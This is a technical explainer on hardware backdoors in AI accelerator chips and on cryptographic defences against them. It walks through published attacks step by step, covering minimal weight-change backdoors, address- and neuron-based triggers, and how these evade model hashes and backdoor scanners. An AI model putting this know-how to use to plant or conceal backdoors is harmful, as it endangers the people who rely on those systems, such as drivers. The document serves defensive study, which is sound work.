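# Function secrecy and computational integrity as defences against hardware backdoors in AI accelerators

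## AI accelerators, hardware backdoors and the two defences

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a block within a larger chip, that runs the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than a general-purpose processor. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are used in data centres, and smaller accelerators are used in cars, cameras and medical devices. Anyone who helps design or manufacture such a chip may be able to alter its circuitry. A hardware trojan is circuitry that an attacker has added or changed in this way. A hardware backdoor is a hardware trojan that makes a neural network give the attacker's chosen output when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears.

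Two properties protect against such a chip without requiring anyone to trust it. Function secrecy keeps the chip from learning which model it is running, and computational integrity lets a trusted party detect a wrong result. Both ideas come from cryptography, where researchers have long studied how one party can hand a calculation to another it does not trust.

### What an accelerator does

The running example in *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) is a car that reads traffic signs. A camera photographs a sign, and software scales the picture to 200 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 120,000 numbers. A neural network turns those numbers into a score for each kind of sign, and the kind with the highest score is taken as the answer.

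The network does this in layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list b (the biases) and applies a non-linear function f:

y = f(Wx + b)

A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result y is the next layer's input. Training fixes the weights and biases, so once the car is on the road, only the picture changes. Nearly all the computation is in the product Wx, which consists of many small, independent multiplications and additions. An accelerator carries out hundreds or thousands of them at once.

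The weights and intermediate results of a typical network do not fit on an AI accelerator chip, so they are stored in a separate memory, as the review *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) explains. In its largest configuration, the Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues studied, reserves 17 memory banks for weights. Each bank has 2,048 lines of 16 bytes, so together they hold about 557,000 eight-bit weights. A face-recognition network in the same study has more than 10 million weights in its last layer alone.

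The accelerator therefore loads the weights in pieces. The car's main processor issues an instruction, and a load engine on the accelerator copies some weights and inputs from the shared memory into the chip's own buffer. A compute engine does the arithmetic on them. A store engine writes the results back, and the cycle repeats until the last layer is done.

In this arrangement, the accelerator receives only fragments of a network, without the network's identity. This falls well short of secrecy. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct a network's architecture from the pattern of memory addresses, reads and writes alone. A trojan inside the chip can read both that pattern and the numbers themselves.

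### From the design file to the car

A design house describes the accelerator in a hardware description language, usually including some ready-made circuit blocks (IP cores) from outside vendors. The accelerator may itself be an IP core in another company's larger chip. Software tools translate the description into a list of logic gates and then into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. Most design houses no longer own a modern factory, so they send the layout file to a foundry, which makes the masks and manufactures the chips. After packaging, an integrator (here the car maker or one of its suppliers) mounts the chip beside a processor and memory and installs the trained model.

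A trojan can enter at nearly every step. Warnecke and colleagues list the designer, the vendor of a circuit block, an outsider who intercepts the design files in transit, and the manufacturer as possible attackers, and they note that a single rogue party is often enough. That party can be one person. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider a foundry employee with access to the files who replaces a standard cell (a small ready-made gate from the foundry's library) with another from the same library. The normal production line then manufactures the altered design. Parties at different stages may also work together, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a metric for how severe such combinations are. An intruder can even add a trojan in the field to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits its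 owner can reconfigure after purchase.

The chip usually exists before the model does, so whoever plants the trojan must find out later what the chip will run.

### Trojans, trained-in backdoors and faults

A hardware trojan generally has two parts: a trigger circuit that detects some rare event, and a payload that then does the harm. The event may be an unusual data value, a sequence of such values, or repeated access to the same memory address. Some payloads leak secrets or drain a battery, but a trojan is a hardware backdoor only if its payload steers the network's output. In a car, for example, the chip might read a stop sign as "right of way" when an attacker has stuck a small patch on it, but read every unmarked stop sign correctly. Clements and Lao were among the first to propose trojans aimed at neural networks, in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). They knew of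 no earlier study of supply-chain security in attacks on machine learning.

A backdoor in the model itself produces the same symptom. The attacker poisons the training data or edits the weights, and the backdoor then works on any chip that runs the model file. A defender who has the file can examine it, and researchers have built detectors for such backdoors. A hardware backdoor leaves the file unchanged, so its cryptographic fingerprint matches the original, the detectors find nothing, and an untampered chip running the same file reads the patched sign correctly. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack that combines the two. The attacker alters a few neurons so that they react strongly to the trigger, but the model still classifies correctly on untampered hardware. Only a hardware trojan that monitors those neurons turns the reaction into a wrong answer.

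Accidental faults also differ in that nobody chooses where they occur. Neural networks tolerate small random errors in their weights fairly well, although an error in the top exponent bit of a floating-point number can do serious damage. Errors chosen by an attacker are far more harmful. In one attack that Lee and colleagues review, 10 to 20 well-placed bit flips reduced a network to random guessing. Simple parity checks, which catch stray single-bit errors, can fail against an attacker who flips several bits or the check bits themselves. Fault injection, for instance with a laser or a glitch in the power supply, is also deliberate, but it disrupts a sound chip during use, whereas a trojan is already in the chip on delivery.

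### Why testing and inspection give weak assurance

A tester can feed the finished chip many inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. This finds trojans that activate often, but is very unlikely to find one that activates only on a particular 64-bit value. At a billion random trials a second, a tester would need nearly 600 years on average to hit that value. Attackers can also design the trigger so that the test inputs rarely activate it. Lee and colleagues cite trojans triggered by values about three standard deviations from the mean, a threshold the attacker estimates from the same data set that users receive for validation.

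Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has certain stated properties, so it does not depend on testers happening to activate the trigger. But proofs require a lot of resources on industrial designs, and somebody has to write down all the properties that matter, as *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) points out. A proof about the design also does not cover changes the foundry makes afterwards. And if the designer is the attacker, the attacker would be running the proof.

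Other tests measure a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation and compare the readings with those from a "golden" chip, one known to be clean. Ordinary variation between chips and measurement noise can hide a small trojan, and the one that Warnecke and colleagues built enlarged the circuit by only 0.24%. Finding a golden chip is a harder problem, because if the trojan came in with the design or a purchased block, every chip in the series has it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) stresses that detection methods that work from the design files do not help the ordinary buyer, since the makers of closed commercial chips do not share those files.

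The remaining option is to take the chip apart. Analysts mill or etch it away, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. This destroys the chip, so it can only clear samples, and the equipment costs millions of dollars according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware reverse engineering. It can also miss a backdoor. Dorschel and colleagues studied images of chips from four manufacturing processes, with nominal feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In all four, they found pairs of cells that perform different logical functions but look identical or nearly identical. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. They then used such pairs to give a small processor a backdoor that this kind of inspection would not reveal.

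Their result holds for one set of images, and more expensive imaging might tell some of the pairs apart. A designer who knows the pairs can keep them out of a sensitive chip. Their comparison method also caught all the cell swaps that earlier researchers had planted in the same data set, so inspection can catch a careless attacker.

Designers can also harden the layout before sending it out for manufacture. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) reports an exercise at the 7-nanometre scale in which 23 designers in four teams defended layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

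Tools for testing the security of AI accelerators are immature. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum et al., 2025) found no standard platform for this testing, and most of the research it surveyed concerns GPUs. It also describes attestation on the H100, in which the chip gives its user cryptographic evidence that a workload is running in a trusted state. That evidence starts from a block of circuitry on the chip itself, so relying on it means trusting the people who made that block.

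All these measures make attacks harder, and they will defeat crude trojans. However, Dorschel and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to defend the silicon itself against a foundry that can change anything it likes. Function secrecy and computational integrity instead limit what an attacker can achieve through a chip that may already be compromised.

### Two ways to use a chip nobody trusts

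Suppose the car's accelerator contains an undiscovered trojan. With function secrecy, the model owner supplies the network in encoded form, and the chip computes on the encoded numbers. These don't reveal whether the network is a sign classifier or a speech recogniser, let alone which weights decide between "stop" and "right of way", so a trojan that waits for particular weights never finds them. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that a limited version of this defence would work against their own attack, since shuffling the weights on their way to the chip would keep the trojan from locating the ones it has to replace. They add that shuffling would not reveal the trojan's presence. The chip could also still corrupt results indiscriminately, and with secrecy alone the car might not detect the errors.

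Under computational integrity, the chip can have access to the whole network and the unencrypted picture, but the car accepts its output only if a small trusted component verifies it. If the chip outputs "right of way" when the correctly run model would output "stop", the output fails the check with overwhelming probability. Lee and colleagues describe one such design, the verifiable ASIC (an ASIC is a chip built for a single purpose). The chip must answer a series of queries about its own matrix multiplications, and a chip that has altered the output has a negligible chance of answering all of them correctly.

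The check adds circuitry and cannot correct errors. After a failed check, the car should discard the answer, but it still has to slow down, try again or use another chip. The check also doesn't test whether the model itself is sound. If someone had trained a backdoor into the sign classifier, a chip that ran the classifier correctly would reproduce the wrong answer and pass.

### Roles and adversaries

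These methods divide the work among a few roles. Two of the roles are specific to garbled circuits, which are encrypted logic circuits that a machine can run without learning the values on their wires.

| Role | Task | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Supplies the trained network | The firm that trained the sign classifier |
| User | Supplies the input and acts on the output | The car, on its driver's behalf |
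| Chip maker | Designs or manufactures the accelerator | The design house, its suppliers and the foundry |
| Garbler | Encrypts the circuit | A trusted computer of the model owner |
| Evaluator | Runs the encrypted circuit | The accelerator |
| Prover | Computes a result and shows that it is correct | The accelerator |
| Verifier | Checks what the prover has shown | A small trusted chip |

One party can fill several roles, and papers differ over which party they distrust. In *GuardianMPC*, Hashemi, Forte and Ganji (2025) distrust the company that supplies the network, which is also the garbler, and the user's own device is the evaluator. In the car, the accelerator is the distrusted party and the evaluator. A guarantee against a cheating garbler does not automatically cover a cheating evaluator, so whether a protocol defends against bad chips depends partly on which party's cheating it guards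 against.

The degree of distrust also matters. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the data it handles. A malicious adversary may deviate in any way; a malicious garbler, for example, might encrypt a different circuit from the one the parties agreed on. A semi-honest accelerator would classify every sign correctly but secretly keep a copy of the weights. An accelerator that turns "stop" into "right of way" deviates from the protocol, so a security proof that assumes semi-honest behaviour does not cover it.

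## How a backdoor in an accelerator changes a model's output

A trojan can change a neural network's output by altering the weights that enter the accelerator's arithmetic or the scores that come out. Warnecke and colleagues altered the weights in their traffic-sign attack. *HAMLOCK*, which a team at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida presented at USENIX Security in 2026, altered the scores. Each attack works only if the attacker can meet several conditions, and the defences prevent the attacker from meeting some of them.

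### A trojan that waits for its model

The traffic-sign attack has four stages. In the first, while the accelerator is still being designed, someone with access to the design files adds a small memory for replacement weights, logic to swap them in, and a way to fill the memory later. While the memory is empty, the chip works as its designers intended, so even checking its outputs for every possible image would not reveal the backdoor.

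The second stage starts once the chip is in cars on the road. The attacker gets access to one of these cars, extracts the trained sign classifier and works out which weights to change so that the network classifies a stop sign with a certain patch as "right of way". Warnecke and colleagues did this without the training data, using 30 photographs of stop signs that they had taken in their own city.

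In the third stage, the attacker loads the changed weights into the trojan, for example in a workshop or through a remote update. An attacker could plant the trojan in every car of a series and arm it in only a few. Different people can alter the chip and compute the weights, and neither group needs to know the details of the other's work.

In the fourth stage, the car runs its original model file. As the weights stream from memory into the chip, the trojan replaces the chosen few, and the chip computes with the replacements. If the car runs any other model, the trojan does nothing. Its circuitry only has to recognise the right weights and never examines the picture, because the altered network itself responds to the patch.

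The chip receives the weights in unlabelled fragments, so the trojan identifies the ones it targets by comparing the memory address of each load with a stored list. Lee and colleagues point out that this is easier on accelerators than on general-purpose processors, because accelerators move data in a regular order that is fixed in advance. An attacker who has the model and knows how it is laid out in memory can therefore predict which address a given weight will be loaded from.

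### How few weights the attack needs

The trojan has room for only a few replacement weights, so the attacker wants the smallest change that works. Warnecke and colleagues call this a minimal backdoor and define it as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the weights of the original network, δ the changes to them, T the trigger, and f(x; θ) the class that a network with weights θ gives to picture x. The attacker looks for

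the δ with the smallest ‖δ‖₀ such that f(x; θ + δ) = "stop" and f(x + T; θ + δ) = "right of way"

for every picture x in a small set of stop signs. The expression ‖δ‖₀ stands for the number of entries in δ that are not zero, which is the number of weights the chip has to replace. The first condition keeps ordinary stop signs working, and the second creates the backdoor. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The researchers settled for approximate solutions that change only the last layer, and counted how many changes it took before 90% of the pictures with a trigger came out as "right of way".

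The number of changes needed depends heavily on the size of the patch. The version of the method that was later run on the chip needed 617 changes with a patch covering 1% of the picture, and seven with a patch covering 6.25%. A larger patch therefore lets the attacker use less circuitry, but people are more likely to notice it on a real street sign. The size of the network matters less. Five changes were enough in the face-recognition network, whose last layer is far larger.

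Quantisation makes the attack harder. Accelerators usually compute with small integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the software rounds each weight to one of, say, 256 levels. The spacing of the levels depends on the largest and smallest weights. One version of the method needed to change only two weights for the 6.25% patch, but the changes were so large that they altered this spacing. After rounding, 43,739 weights differed from the original, far too many for a small trojan to store. Warnecke and colleagues therefore used a version that penalises large changes. It modifies a few more weights but doesn't affect the rest.

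### What happened on a real accelerator

The researchers built the trojan into the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, the commercial accelerator described earlier, and ran it on an FPGA board. After quantisation, seven changes were no longer enough to reach a 90% success rate. Adding more raised the rate until it levelled off at 83%, after about 40 changes. The researchers chose 30 as a good compromise, and with that number the attack succeeded on 78.15% of the pictures with a trigger. The patch therefore fails about one time in five, which may be a problem for an attacker who needs a particular car to misread a particular sign, but the attack still succeeds often enough to be disastrous for a car maker.

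The backdoored network was correct on about 94% of clean images, compared with 94.49% for the quantised original and 97.43% for the original before quantisation. Quantisation therefore lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, while the backdoor had almost no effect. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles, so timing the circuit would not reveal it either.

Warnecke and colleagues give the 30 changed weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this figure fits only the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. The whole network has many millions, so the share changed is far smaller.

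Warnecke and colleagues loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, so their demonstration of the third stage did not include the separate loading channel that a fixed chip would need. They argue that the attack carries over easily to fixed chips and note that Google's TPU has a similar architecture, but they did not manufacture a fixed chip. The attacker also needs access twice, first to the design or the factory and later to the car. The researchers concede that this is a lot to assume, but think nation states and multinational corporations could do it.

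A software update might also disarm the trojan, but this protection is weak. The trojan in its present form acts only on the exact model it was programmed for, yet the same weight changes still produced a high success rate after the researchers trained the model further on new pictures, for up to 20 passes through the data. They suggest that a trojan could accept weights that match the original only in their leading bits.

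### Why hashes and scans of the model miss it

The hash of the model file, its cryptographic fingerprint, still matches the original even while the chip is computing with different weights.

Backdoor scanners miss a hardware backdoor because they examine the model file or run it on a trusted computer, while the backdoored network exists only inside the accelerator. This is true both of scanners that search for shortcuts from one class to another and of those that use a second network trained to tell tampered models from clean ones. Measuring the accelerator's accuracy does not expose the backdoor either, since the small loss looks like the normal effect of quantisation.

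Another group of detectors looks for unusual values inside the network while it processes an image. These might detect the attack if they had access to the accelerator's actual intermediate results. But Warnecke and colleagues expect this monitoring to slow the system so much that using an accelerator would no longer be worthwhile. The values would also have to come from the chip under suspicion.

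In principle, a tester can detect the backdoor by running the same pictures through the accelerator and through the quantised model in software, then comparing the answers. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but does not identify the trigger. The tester may need a great many pictures, because the accelerator and the software agree on nearly all ordinary ones and the tester does not know what patch to add. Computational integrity avoids this guessing by checking the answer to the picture the car is about to act on.

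### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

The traffic-sign attack puts the whole backdoor in the chip, whereas *HAMLOCK* splits it between the chip and the model. A slightly altered model recognises the trigger, and the chip produces the wrong answer. This requires the chip's manufacturer, or someone working there, to have the model. *HAMLOCK* considers two ways this could happen. A customer may download an already altered model from a public repository and send it to the manufacturer, or may send a clean model they trained themselves, which the manufacturer then alters.

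The researchers first tried a simpler combination, in which the chip monitors a model with an ordinary software backdoor. This did not work well because no single neuron reliably separated pictures with the trigger from pictures without it, and monitoring many neurons would require a conspicuous amount of extra circuitry. They therefore altered up to three neurons so that the trigger drives their outputs well above the values that clean pictures produce. The chip then has to read only the sign of a number, or its exponent, which gives its rough size. If the values are high enough, a second small circuit adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's class, making it the highest.

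The team tested this with small square patches on four standard image datasets and three network designs. The ranges below cover the different networks, and the last column gives the largest loss in any version of the attack.

| Test pictures | Success with one altered neuron | Success with three | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
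| German traffic signs | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 points |

On sound hardware, the same altered models assigned at most 0.6% of the pictures with a trigger to the attacker's class. The three-neuron version is less reliable because its neurons lie deeper in the network and do not receive the patch as direct input. But a defender who inspects the first layer neuron by neuron will not find it. It also needs little data. In one test, the success rate was 70% with five sample pictures and 98% with 500.

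Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, flagged none of the altered models, but they also missed DFBA, a purely software backdoor used for comparison, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, give a better test. They try to distinguish pictures with a trigger from clean ones by how the network reacts to them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.89 and 1.0 against DFBA but only between 0.47 and 0.51 against *HAMLOCK*, because its altered models don't misbehave without the malicious chip.

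Retraining the model or removing suspicious neurons also failed to clean it. The one-neuron attack still worked every time, and the three-neuron attack worked at least 89.5% of the time. Retraining did not remove the response to the patch because the model already gave the right answers on patched pictures, so there was nothing to correct.

A hash of the weights is more likely to expose this attack than the traffic-sign attack, because this attack changes the weights. Customers who trained their own model would see a mismatch if they could read the weights back from the finished device, but the researchers consider that practically impossible. Customers who downloaded the altered model would compute their hash from the altered file, so they would see no mismatch.

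The extra circuitry takes up at most 0.10% of the chip's area. Power consumption rises by no more than 0.05% in two of the three accelerator designs, and by up to 3.39% in the third, a very small design that draws only 0.70 milliwatts. These figures come from design software for a 45-nanometre process, not from a manufactured chip. The team reasonably argues that hardware detection tests would miss the trojan because it is so small, but ran no such tests.

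The attack is simplest on a chip built for one fixed model, because the attacker knows in advance which circuit will compute which neuron. On an accelerator that runs many models, the trojan is in a few of the arithmetic units, and the software that prepares the model must send the altered neurons to those units, so the attacker needs to control that software as well as the chip.

A hardware backdoor can also have trigger conditions that are hard to build into a model alone. In one test, two patches had no effect separately but always caused the wrong answer when used together. A counter could keep the backdoor inactive until a car had driven a certain distance, long after any acceptance test, and investigators might then mistake the failure for wear. Such incidents have not been widely reported in real AI accelerators.

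### Older and newer trojans

Many earlier proposals assumed that the attacker already knew the model when the chip went into production. The trojan that Clements and Lao proposed in 2018 monitors a small fraction of the neurons for the pattern that one chosen input produces. In Hu-Fu, also proposed in 2018, the attacker trains the model so that a subset of its weights gives a wrong answer when a physical wire activates that subset. *HAMLOCK* describes both and points out that Hu-Fu needs someone at the device to operate the wire. Knowing the model in advance is realistic for a chip that will only ever run one network, but not for a DPU or a TPU. The programmable trojan does not require that knowledge.

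*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes a more recent attack, in which the attacker has tampered with a compiler but never sees the user's model or training data. The compiler, FINN, turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA, with separate hardware for each layer. The trojan sits in the last layer, which produces the class scores, and counts the input images. On every Nth image, or on every image from the Nth onward, it raises one score, lowers one or swaps two.

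Accuracy fell by 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points, depending on the version. The most damaging version took a digit classifier from 92.96% to 10.12%, which is about chance level. FINN's own check missed the trojan because it runs one picture and then resets the circuit, so the counter never gets far enough. But with N set to 5, as it was in these tests, anyone who ran a few dozen test pictures on the finished board would notice the drop. The researchers say an attacker could choose a larger N. The trojan is also comparatively large, adding up to 6.71% more lookup tables, the small blocks that hold an FPGA's logic.

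In *FINN-Tro* the attacker chooses when the network fails, but not on which picture. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trojan that responds to the input. It targets an accelerator for spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, running a network that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Once the trigger appears, the trojan forces one neuron in the first layer to fire constantly, and the network classifies every card as hearts. The attack doesn't replace any weights, and the trojan added only 62 lookup tables to the accelerator's 44,704.

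Other trojans only reduce the network's accuracy. The six in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* gradually alter the weights of a small image classifier until its accuracy on the FPGA falls as low as 15.2%, with about 0.30% more logic. The attacker chooses which weights to alter by calculating how strongly each one affects the result, which again requires knowing the model. It is hard to tell when a gradual decline began and easy to blame it on changed conditions, but users who keep measuring accuracy will eventually notice it.

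Less has been published on language models. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 *IEEE Micro* article by Dharavath and others on trojans in accelerators for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They list it among attacks that severely reduce accuracy, which is easier than making a model give a chosen answer. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the *HAMLOCK* researchers, says he expects that monitoring neurons will also work on chips that run language models, with different effects on the output. His team is working on such attacks, but he gave no results.

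*CacheTrap* (2025) targets language models, but it uses a memory fault in a sound chip rather than a trojan. The attacker flips one bit in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. The weights and the user's input stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the attack. A trojan inside the chip could in principle alter the same values, but as with the attacks on image classifiers, the difficulty would be working out what those values mean.

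### What a targeted backdoor needs

A trojan that only wants to do damage can corrupt numbers at random. To turn "stop" into "right of way" on the attacker's cue, it needs four things:

1. Knowledge of the model. Warnecke and colleagues assume that the attacker extracts it from a car, and in *HAMLOCK* the manufacturer receives it from the customer or knows the altered download. Without it, an attacker can still raise the third score in the last layer, as in *FINN-Tro*, but cannot tell whether that score stands for "stop" or for a speed limit. Function secrecy aims to withhold this knowledge from the chip.
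2. A way to recognise the right weights or the trigger while the chip is running. The traffic-sign trojan uses memory addresses, and *HAMLOCK* uses a few neurons whose location the attacker knows. Both fail if the numbers arrive in an order or an encoding that the attacker did not foresee, which is the other effect of function secrecy.
3. A place to make the change. This can be the buffer that holds the weights, a neuron in the middle of the network or the final scores. An untrusted chip always has such places, since it handles all the numbers, and neither defence removes them.
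4. Acceptance of the wrong output. The car has to act on "right of way" as if the model had really said so. Computational integrity denies the attacker this last step, even if the other three have succeeded.

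## What function secrecy and computational integrity each guarantee

The exact definitions of function secrecy and computational integrity determine how far they protect against a targeted backdoor. Cryptographers usually write these definitions as games between an attacker and a trusted party.

### Function secrecy as a guessing game

The attacker designs the chip and names two functions, f₀ and f₁. They might be a sign classifier and a speech recogniser, or two sign classifiers that differ in a single weight. A trusted party tosses a coin b, encodes the function f_b and an input, and gives the chip only the encoded data. The chip does its computation and then guesses the coin. Its advantage is

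Adv = |2 · Pr[guess = b] − 1|

A chip that guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while a chip that is always right has an advantage of 1. A method provides function secrecy if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as the length k of the secret keys grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every further power. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which describes a system that lets a small trusted processor use an untrusted GPU, defines model privacy in much the same way. Whatever the untrusted side sees must look alike for any two models from an agreed family, such as all networks of a given size.

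The attacker in this game has a full copy of both functions. This matches the car example, where Warnecke and colleagues assume that the attacker has already extracted the sign classifier from a vehicle. Even if the model file is public, a chip that cannot win the game cannot detect whether the encoded network it is running is that classifier, so it also cannot locate a particular weight.

### What the chip may still learn

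The two functions have to match in everything that the method openly reveals. Otherwise the attacker could name a tiny network and a huge one, and the chip would win by measuring the size of the encoded data. Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway, in *Adaptively Secure Garbling with Applications to One-Time Programs and Secure Outsourcing* (2012), describe this permitted leakage with a side-information function Φ. They give three examples for a logic circuit:

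- Φ_size reveals the number of inputs, outputs and gates.
- Φ_topo also reveals how the wires connect the gates, and hides only what each gate does.
- Φ_circ reveals the entire circuit.

A scheme that is secure with respect to Φ_circ can hide the picture perfectly and still provide no function secrecy. A claim that a method is "private" therefore means little until its designers specify Φ. The circuit can also be public while the weights enter it as encrypted inputs, which reveals the architecture to the chip but not the weights. Hashemi and colleagues hide both the architecture and the weights with private function evaluation, which conceals the function as well as the inputs.

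Bellare and colleagues mostly use a stricter game than the two-function game. The chip receives either a real encoding or a fake one made by a program called a simulator, which is given only Φ(f) and, in some versions, the output. If the chip cannot distinguish the two, the real encoding reveals nothing useful beyond what the simulator was given. Security in this game implies security in the two-function game, but the reverse does not always hold.

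A neural network's size can help identify it. One with 16 layers and 138.4 million weights is probably VGG16, a standard image classifier. Designers can add dummy layers or gates until several networks look the same size, but the chip then has to compute those too.

The game covers only the data that the chip receives, so timing needs separate attention. A trojan can also count clock cycles, or how often the trusted processor sends the chip work. If the processor sends one layer at a time, that count reveals the network's depth. Timing reveals less about the input picture because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, standard networks carry out the same operations whatever the input. To hide the depth too, a designer has to run every network for the same fixed time.

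### Integrity as completeness and soundness

For computational integrity, take a function F and an input x. The chip returns a result, possibly with some evidence that it is correct. The verifier then outputs either an answer ỹ or the symbol ⊥, which stands for rejection. Integrity requires two conditions:

- Completeness: if the chip follows its instructions, the verifier outputs F(x).
- Soundness: for every F, every x and every chip with realistic computing power, Pr[ỹ ≠ F(x) and ỹ ≠ ⊥] < t.

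Completeness and soundness are both necessary, because a verifier could be complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything. Tramèr and Boneh call these conditions correctness and t-integrity, where t is the error probability. With the settings in their experiments, a chip running a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result accepted.

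This number differs from the failure rate of an ordinary component. If a trojan produces a wrong answer, the check will almost certainly detect it. If the car then stops using the chip, the trojan has only one chance to get a wrong answer accepted.

The words "every x" matter most for backdoors. Testing a chip on a million pictures shows how it behaves on similar pictures, but soundness also covers inputs that no tester thought of, such as a stop sign with a patch on it.

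### Three separate properties of a garbling scheme

Cryptographers treat secrecy and integrity as separate goals even when one method provides both. A garbling scheme, the general form of a garbled circuit, is an example. The garbler turns a function f into a garbled function F, an encoding key e and a decoding key d. The key e turns the input x into a garbled input X. The chip computes the garbled output Y = F(X), and decoding Y with d either gives the answer f(x) or rejects Y. Bellare and colleagues define three security properties for such a scheme.

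| Property | What the chip holds | What the chip must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | F, X and d | Learn anything beyond f(x) and Φ(f) |
| Obliviousness | F and X | Learn anything beyond Φ(f), including f(x) |
| Authenticity | F and X | Produce an output other than F(X) that d accepts |

None of privacy, obliviousness and authenticity implies either of the others. An authentic scheme need not be private or oblivious. If the garbler attached an unencrypted copy of f and x, the chip could read both but would be no better at forging an output, since the attacker in the authenticity game chooses f and x anyway. Obliviousness does not imply privacy, because the garbler could hide a copy of f inside F under a key that is part of d, and the chip could recover f as soon as it received d. A private scheme may also fail to be oblivious, since it may let the chip read the final answer, which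 an oblivious scheme must prevent.

The scheme used in the car should provide both obliviousness and authenticity. The car's trusted part keeps e and d, and the accelerator does not need access to the result, such as whether a stop sign was detected. Bellare and colleagues use the same two properties for secure outsourcing, in which a client gives a computation to a worker it does not trust. *Dash* (Sander, Berndt and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for running garbled neural networks on GPUs, also lists input privacy, output privacy and integrity as separate guarantees.

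All three games assume an honest garbler. They therefore apply when the garbler is trusted and the chip is suspect, but not when a dishonest model supplier garbles the wrong network.

A guarantee can also fail if the attacker sees F before choosing x. In the basic, static version of each game, the attacker chooses f and x together, before seeing F. But a real system may save time by delivering the garbled network to the chip before taking the picture, and an attacker could then study F before choosing what to put in front of the camera. Security against such an attacker requires the adaptive version of the game, in which x may depend on F.

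Experienced cryptographers have overlooked this difference. Bellare and colleagues found gaps in the security proofs of two earlier constructions that needed adaptive security. For one of them, they built a counterexample, a garbling scheme that was secure in the static game but insecure in the adaptive game even after applying the earlier researchers' method for strengthening it. Their remedy masks F and d with random numbers and releases the masks only with the input. In the car, each encoded picture would then come with at least as much data as the garbled network. They also give much shorter versions, but the proofs for those treat a hash function as if it were perfectly random.

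### Changing a decision without seeing the scores

Suppose the sign classifier gives "stop" a score of 7 and "right of way" a score of 4, so the correct answer is "stop". The trusted part of the car hides each score by adding a secret random number between 0 and 99 and keeping only the last two digits of the sum. If the secret numbers are 31 and 58, the chip sees the following values.

| | Stop | Right of way |
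|---|---|---|
| True score | 7 | 4 |
| Secret mask | 31 | 58 |
| What the chip sees | 38 | 62 |
| What the chip returns | 38 | 67 |
| Score after the car removes the mask | 7 | 9 |

The secrecy here is perfect. Each masked score is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the true scores are, so 38 and 62 reveal nothing about them. But the chip has still changed "stop" to "right of way" by adding 5 to the second number, because subtracting the mask does not remove the added 5.

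The same arithmetic applies in a working system described in Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom*. The trusted processor adds a random list r to the input x of each layer. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W and returns (x + r)W, which equals xW + rW. The trusted processor computed rW beforehand, so it can subtract it to get xW. If the GPU adds 5 to one entry of its reply, the corresponding entry of xW ends up 5 too high. The complete system has an integrity check that catches this, but *Slalom* also measures a version with masking alone, which would accept the change. The masks hide the picture and not the model, but any other numbers masked this way could be altered by the same method.

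The trojan still needs a trigger. If the car also masks the picture, the chip cannot detect a patch on the sign, but the trojan could activate after a certain number of pictures, as the *FINN-Tro* trojan does, or on a certain date. The attacker can then choose the answer and when the chip gives it, but not which sign it is given for.

To choose the answer, the attacker has to know that the second score belongs to "right of way". The trusted part of the car can hide this by shuffling the scores into a secret order. With two scores, the chip then adds its 5 to "right of way" half the time. The other half of the time, it raises "stop" from 7 to 12, which leaves the decision unchanged.

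With 40 kinds of sign and a large enough addition, the car reads "right of way", as the attacker intends, one time in 40. It still reads "stop" one time in 40, and in the other 38 cases it reads some other, arbitrary sign. Hiding the order means the attacker can only guess which sign the car will read, but the car still gets a wrong answer nearly every time, and the attacker's one-in-40 chance of success is far from negligible.

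The shuffle also has to be random and change. If every version of the software lists "right of way" second, the attacker can learn that position from any copy of the model, however well the encoding hides the scores. If the order is secret but fixed, an attacker who can watch the car's reactions can try each position until they find the right one.

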